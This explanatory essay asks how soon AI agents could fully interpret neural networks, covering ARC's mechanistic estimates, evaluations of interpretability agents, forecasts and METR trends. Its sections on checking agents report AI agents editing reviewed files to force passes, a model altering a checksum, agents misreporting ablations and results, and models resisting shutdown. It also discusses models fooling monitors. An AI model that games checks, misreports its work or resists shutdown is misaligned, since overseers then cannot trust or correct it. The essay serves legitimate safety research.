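This difference is right if it is positive when `x0` is larger and negative when `x1` is larger. Four of the formulas each apply only where one particular number is always larger, so the appropriate coefficient only has to be bigger than the other. The remaining two apply where the numbers can be almost equal and either can be larger, so `a0` and `a1` have to be nearly the same. They match to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

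Because they aren't quite equal, the network gets a thin wedge of cases wrong. For numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero, the wedge contains about 1 in 13,000 cases (1 in 2π × 2¹¹), which is very close to the measured error rate. ARC calls a figure like this a mechanistic estimate because it follows from the network's structure and not from a sample of its answers. This estimate took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

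An accurate estimate might still come from a bad explanation, such as a long list of checks that all happened to come out well. ARC therefore also counts how surprising each check is. A fact that had even odds beforehand counts as one bit, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2¹¹ counts as 11 bits. For the ten-parameter network, the count is:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the 10 parameters is positive or negative | 10 |
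| Whether each of 4 weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 formulas | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in 2 formulas | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Surprise accounting adds to the total any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation, though here there is almost none. This penalises a vague explanation, which leaves the accuracy as surprising as before.

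ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Nobody has measured that number for this network. It can't exceed the size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each of the ten weights takes 32. ARC finds 40 bits plausible, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal to get so few errors. Someone who instead confirmed 1,000 answers one at a time, each with even odds, would reach a total of 1,000 bits without explaining anything.

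### The network with 432 parameters

Checking every formula stops working in larger networks because the number of formulas grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to estimate the accuracy about as well as sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC is less sure that this amounts to a full understanding.

ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network do. One holds the largest number seen so far, not counting the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the largest of all or most of the numbers so far. This gave ARC the idea for a hand-built network that finds the maximum of the list with each number left out in turn. It has 22 neurons and is right 99 percent of the time, which is better than the trained network.

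By the levels used for software, ARC's version was better than a behavioural rewrite, but ARC still didn't understand the original network. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its own version, and its approximations left errors that it hadn't accounted for. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy even as well as random sampling does.

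Keane, one of the readers who took up the challenge, sorted the neurons into groups such as comparators and "wave neurons", and found that the comparators respond in a distinct pattern to each gap between the largest and second-largest numbers. Someone then asked whether Keane could use this account to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane partly succeeded by treating the network as a series of linear steps once it is known which neurons are active. Seven months after the release, Hilton (2026) still described these networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully in a talk about them, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target.

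ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In May 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that calculates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate the probability of events 100 times too rare to be likely to appear in a comparable sample. This is close to what Olah wants, since a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to turn up in tests. But the method relies on the weights being random, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

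ARC's goal in *Competing with sampling* is full understanding by an algorithm, whereas most interpretability research aims for partial understanding by people. If ARC succeeds, a company might learn how often its model would do something terrible without anyone being able to explain why.

The finished weights may not be enough to explain a network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. In a June 2026 overview of the work, an ARC researcher therefore proposes watching a network during training and recording structure as it forms. Reverse engineers of software rarely get to watch a program being written. The researcher concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

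### Agents that explain networks

The estimate of 1,500 agents for Sonnet's dictionary assumed that agents could explain features and test the explanations. They can certainly run the experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already explained, including the one that completes the sentence about Mary and John. The agent formed hypotheses, wrote its own test prompts and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. A second model then compared its explanations with the published ones.

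The agent did fairly well, but so did a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that repeated experiments do improve on one-shot explanations, so the evidence is mixed. Haklay and colleagues were more worried about the grading, because an agent could lose marks for a correct answer if the published description it was graded against was wrong. According to its published description, one head attends to the previous word, but when they checked 150 texts, the previous word got the most attention in only 42 percent of them.

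Claude had also memorised the Mary and John circuit, including the positions of individual heads, and didn't mention this while working. To see whether it was using the experimental results at all, the researchers mixed random noise into them. Its accuracy held up until the results were more than 70 percent noise and then fell sharply, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

Their alternative test needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. The researchers measured this change for every pair of heads, then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 on how well it put interchangeable heads together. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21, still far below 1. The test also checks only which heads belong together, so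 a wrong description of what they do would pass.

Keeping the answer secret would at least prevent memorisation. Stephen Casper set two puzzles in which people had to work out the rule used to label a network's training data. The solvers got the first one right. For the second, *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* explains how the network works but argues that finding the original rule would be intractable, because the network hadn't learned it. A network may therefore not contain the rule its trainers had in mind, whereas a binary does contain what the compiler made of the source code.

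Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agents on a narrower job. The agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2, an open model from Google. There are 20 such tasks. The researchers scored each choice on how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with other features, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and whether adding it to the model's activations steers the output towards the concept. They compared the results with features that experts had chosen:

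| Measure | Experts' features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | 100 (by definition) | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Separation from similar texts | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but much worse at finding features that change what the model writes. They sometimes misread their own results. Opus 5 designed a sensible comparison for Portuguese, then chose a feature that responded more strongly to the English text (4.50) than to the Portuguese text (3.81). On another task, it correctly rejected a promising feature for cats after noticing that the feature also responded to "Copycat killer". The gap between agents and experts may already be smaller, because none of the ten agents was GPT-6 Astra, which solved far more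 software reverse engineering tasks than its predecessor.

### Checking the agents' reports

In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Tan had seen agents claim to have switched off components that their code had left on. One agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on a list.

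Tan's group built another agent to catch such problems by rerunning the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Over 90 percent failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of whether the claims fit the evidence. Many failures were mundane, such as missing packages, and the human projects had them too. In more serious cases, one agent reported that its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, and another claimed that a circuit was important, though removing it did less damage than removing random components.

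Human reviewers found 87 problems in these projects. The checking agent found 67 of those and 51 others, or 118 in all. If all of these problems are real and the humans and the agent miss problems independently, a standard estimate of the total is 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153, so both missed about 15. If some problems are hard for both to find, they missed more. The human reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for projects by other agents and about an hour for projects by people.

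The checking agent also needed watching. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass, much as Claude had changed the checksum in Lewis's project. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this. Tan acknowledged in the talk that nobody yet knew how to evaluate such an agent.

### Whether a partial test is enough

Much software work proceeds without an exact test, including the replacement of old business systems and Astbury's rebuild of Xenon 2. Gao argues that interpretability research can do the same, because research on AI capabilities has advanced quickly with imperfect benchmarks, and a metric is useful as long as current methods are far from a perfect score. Some evidence suggests that agents can work this way too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods against ten kinds of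 bad behaviour and used public benchmarks to measure success. The best methods significantly reduced all ten.

A partial test could save a lot of labour. If a person needs 15 minutes to check the explanation of a feature, checking all 34 million entries in Sonnet's dictionary would take about 4,700 person-years, more than the original estimate for the whole job. Suppose a fifth of the agents' explanations are wrong, and an automatic test passes every correct one and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones. About 6.1 million explanations would fail. Checking only those by hand would take 850 person-years, or less if agents retried them first.

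That would leave 680,000 wrong explanations among those that passed, or 2.4 percent. People could estimate this rate by checking a random 1,000 of them, which would take only 250 hours and should turn up about 24 mistakes. They wouldn't know which of the remaining explanations were wrong, but the standard adopted for the forecast allows a small rate of error, which Filan suggested treating as random.

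But these errors probably wouldn't be random. Every test that runs a network on data is weakest for behaviour that the data rarely bring out. Agents that work towards a score also tend to find its gaps, as the permuter did with match percentages. The network itself might add to the problem. The ARC overview argues against trusting samples of a model's behaviour because training has optimised the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

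A company can accept a partial test of its new returns system because a missed rule usually leads a trade customer to complain, and someone then fixes it. That works only when the first failure does limited harm. For some of the behaviour that Olah wants to rule out, there may be no chance to correct the explanation after the first failure.

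## Other comparison classes and published forecasts

The estimate of 3,600 years comes from treating a network as a large program. A network is also a system whose mechanisms nobody designed, and the subject of a research field only a few years old. Each description groups it with different past cases, and the outcomes differed between those groups. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

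Life insurance gives a simple example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 in 1,000 men aged 50 die within a year, but the rate is 8 in 1,000 for those who smoke and 1 in 1,000 for those who run marathons. A 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups, so an insurer could justify any of three prices. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but it may have records of just 40 such men. If none of them died, it would estimate the customer's risk at zero, which is obviously too low.

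Unlike an insurer, who can collect more records, forecasters cannot collect more examples of people completely explaining a frontier model, so they have to argue about which properties made past cases quick, slow or impossible.

| | Program | Animal brain | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody designed the mechanism | Yes | No | No |
| Researchers can read every part | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researchers can rerun it exactly | Usually | No | Yes |
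| Somebody has fully understood one | Yes, small ones | No | Only tiny ones |

A network should be compared with brains if design matters most, and with programs if access matters most. The record contains no finished projects for brains.

### A worm and a games console

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its usual form has 302 neurons. In 1986, after more than a decade of work, biologists published a nearly complete diagram of the connections between those neurons. Forty years later, nobody can use that diagram to predict everything the worm will do.

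This is partly because the diagram leaves a lot out. It shows which neurons connect, but not what each connection does to a signal. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether complete data would solve the problem. It applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers. Another team had already photographed the chip's circuits and traced 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from that work could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall while recording the state of every transistor. Engineers already understand how such processors work, so Jonas and Kording could check their findings against the right answer.

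They first studied the chip by damaging it, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped exactly one game for 186. Those 186 belonged to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that only one game happened to need while starting, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors.

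Next, they looked for transistors whose activity tracked something on the screen. A few responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, which in a brain would suggest that they represent brightness, but the five that the paper displays had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. Other methods got some things right. One found patterns of activity that matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

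A small team designed the chip in a few years, so it certainly has an explanation, and the methods failed to find it. In the terms used earlier for software, Jonas and Kording had a perfect running copy but remained far from a working understanding. They admit that they used the methods naively and could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some. Yona's reverse engineers work this way, starting with a guess about what a programmer would have built. Researchers who study brains or networks have far less to base such guesses on.

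Some biologists think the lesson applies to their own work. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of single-cell research, compares the processor experiment with the study of how genes regulate one another and warns that explicit models of whole regulatory networks may not be feasible.

### What networks offer that brains don't

Besides reading every number in a network and rerunning it, researchers can change one part and keep everything else the same. Neel Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. The technique, activation patching, swaps activations between runs as causal scrubbing does:

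1. Ask the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and save its activations.
2. Ask which sport Babe Ruth plays, but replace the activations in one part of the model with the saved ones.
3. See whether the answer changes from baseball to basketball. If it does, that part carries information about the sport.

Nobody can do this with a living brain, because an experimenter can't return it to an earlier state and change one thing.

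Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated processor, but it wasn't enough because they couldn't control the code the processor ran. They could only watch it start three games, each of which used many circuits at once, and they thought choosing the code would have made their damage tests far more informative. Interpretability researchers can choose any prompts, including pairs that differ by one name. The record from biology is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to how fast people can study networks, though it still suggests that an undesigned system may have no explanation short enough to use.

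Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead. Nanda described a study in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have found and rewritten the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had instead added a much stronger fact that overrode the old one. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome".

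### Dates and verdicts from people in the field

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He compared this to an MRI scan. His main reason was recent progress. A year earlier, researchers couldn't identify millions of concepts inside a model or trace the steps of its reasoning, and by the time he wrote, they could do some of both. He also cited an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams worked out what it was, some with the help of interpretability tools.

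The essay also gives a nearer goal for Anthropic, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That deadline is a few weeks away, or a year away if Amodei meant the end of 2027. He worried that interpretability might come too late because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Eric Ho, the founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, was more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, soon after Amodei's essay, he predicted that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", though he called himself very biased. He reasoned that researchers have perfect access to a network, and that their tools improve as AI does because they use language models to work out what the network's features mean. A host objected that the models will also keep getting more complex. Ho answered that Goodfire's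 techniques already work on a model with 671 billion parameters, but he had just called the result a partial mapping with all sorts of flaws. He also said that full understanding might require a new idea of what a network's basic units are, and it is hard to predict when someone will have such an idea.

Nanda had lowered his expectations. Wiblin, the host, summarises Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". A post on Tildes, *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, quotes Nanda himself saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He didn't see a realistic way to understand enough of a model's messy details to give the guarantees that some people want. He had once hoped to reverse engineer models completely, so his pessimism is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

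Gao responded to such pessimism that December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, rejecting claims that the ambitious goal was dead. Gao's modest next target is a version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, that people can interpret. Studying it would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao gives no dates. One reader who supported the goal thought a research programme should count as promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour.

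| Forecaster | When | Target | Date or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | April 2025 | Diagnose problems reliably in very advanced models | 2030 to 2035 |
| Anthropic's goal | April 2025 | Detect most model problems | 2027 |
| Ho | 2025 | Understand everything in a network | 2028 |
| Nanda | July 2025 | Understand a model well enough for robust guarantees | No realistic path |
| Gao | December 2025 | Interpret a model like GPT-1 | No date |

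### Two prediction markets

People also bet on interpretability on Manifold, a site where traders use play money and a market's price serves as a probability. The larger of two relevant markets is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*. Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, will judge the outcome. Traders are betting on whether anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a language model that AI researchers and cognitive scientists wouldn't have recognised in 2006. A pattern that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower wouldn't count, because older AI programs could store facts like that, but one that helps to explain how a model can talk like a person might.

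The market price was 26 percent in May 2026. A full explanation of a frontier model would presumably include at least one such pattern, so traders should have given it no more than a 26 percent chance of arriving by the same date. But they were also betting on what Yudkowsky would accept, and he expected the answer to be no when he set up the question.

The other market is closer to a forecast of full understanding, but its price is nearly useless. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* had only eight traders and stood at 33 percent in April 2026. As a commenter pointed out, the title doesn't match the rules. The market pays out only if researchers broadly agree that they fully understand GPT-2, and otherwise it stays open, so the 33 percent isn't an estimate of how much of the model people have explained. The price could also be low even if everyone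 expected eventual success, because a trader who is sure it will happen in 2050 has little reason to tie up money until then.

### Detecting most problems or explaining everything

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. At Lewis's pace, a billion would take one person about 107,000 years of work, but Amodei's forecast doesn't require anyone to do it, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without explaining every cell in the body. Nanda thinks interpretability is already useful for safety. He used to expect a low chance of enormous success and now expects a high chance of moderate success. Of these forecasts, only Ho's gives a date for something like full understanding.

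One of Nanda's own investigations shows how much less work a narrow question can take, as the team didn't need to examine any activations. Some models had resisted being shut down while working through maths problems, which looked like an early sign of dangerous behaviour. A colleague read the reasoning that a model wrote out as it worked, and found that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. The team then told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, and the resistance disappeared.

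Such results don't show what a model will never do. According to Wiblin, it would help to pick up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time. That would catch about 81 percent of what the model is thinking about, so Nanda wants to combine interpretability with other safeguards. If three safeguards each independently missed 19 percent of dangerous cases, only about 0.7 percent would get past all three. But a model trying to hide something might defeat several at once. A reader of Gao's post suggested that, in the worst case, an AI could encrypt its thoughts and pass every test.

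Gao defends the harder goal by arguing that an approach is more likely to keep working on new kinds of AI if people know why it works. Gao compares the alternative to fixing broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away. Someone who expects the simpler methods to fail on future models has a reason to pursue full understanding, even if detecting most problems would be enough today.

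### How fast AI labour is growing

Nanda estimated that the field had a couple of hundred people. At Lewis's pace, 200 people would need 18 years to do 3,600 person-years of work. If AI made them ten times as fast, they would need less than two years, so the amount of help from AI matters more than most other assumptions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, it will reach 1,800 hours,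 or one person-year, around September 2028.

METR's time horizon trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. While the trend lasts, an error of that size shifts the forecast date by only about four months.

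The trend's implications for real work are less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with data on the tasks that AI handles inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the actual horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any forecast date by about a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer.

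Horizon length also differs from research speed, which METR studied directly at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI labour probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

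Some people think forecasts for the 2030s underestimate how soon this labour will reach interpretability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that could replace half of human workers would have to handle long and varied tasks.
2. Such AI could also do most interpretability research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.
3. AI companies can put new models to work on their own research long before the rest of the economy has adapted to them.
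4. So interpretability should speed up enormously before AI causes mass unemployment.

The third step is convincing, because companies like Anthropic already use AI this way. But a company can also use its AI labour to build stronger models. The doubling METR found was in how fast models improve, so the work of explaining them may grow as fast as the tools improve.

### More explanations than anyone can check

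The argument also assumes that interpretability is the kind of work AI does well. METR's trend comes from tasks with checkable answers, and companies have improved their models most on such tasks because they can check the answers automatically during training. As the previous section described, nobody has a complete check for an explanation of a network. Running a thousand times as many agents could therefore produce far more explanations without making it easier to tell which are right.

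AI might help devise better checks, but the early evidence for this is weak. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Interpretability needs similar skills, because it involves designing tests for explanations and judging arguments that have no answer key. Models are getting better at designing evaluations, though. METR rated recent ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as borderline above the bar, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

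Amodei's target is easier to check than full understanding. A team can plant a flaw in a model, as an Anthropic team did, and see whether a method finds it. Agents could run that test thousands of times and use the results to improve their methods, so AI labour may produce reliable detection of known kinds of problem well before a full explanation. But the test covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant, and a flaw that arose in training may look nothing like them.
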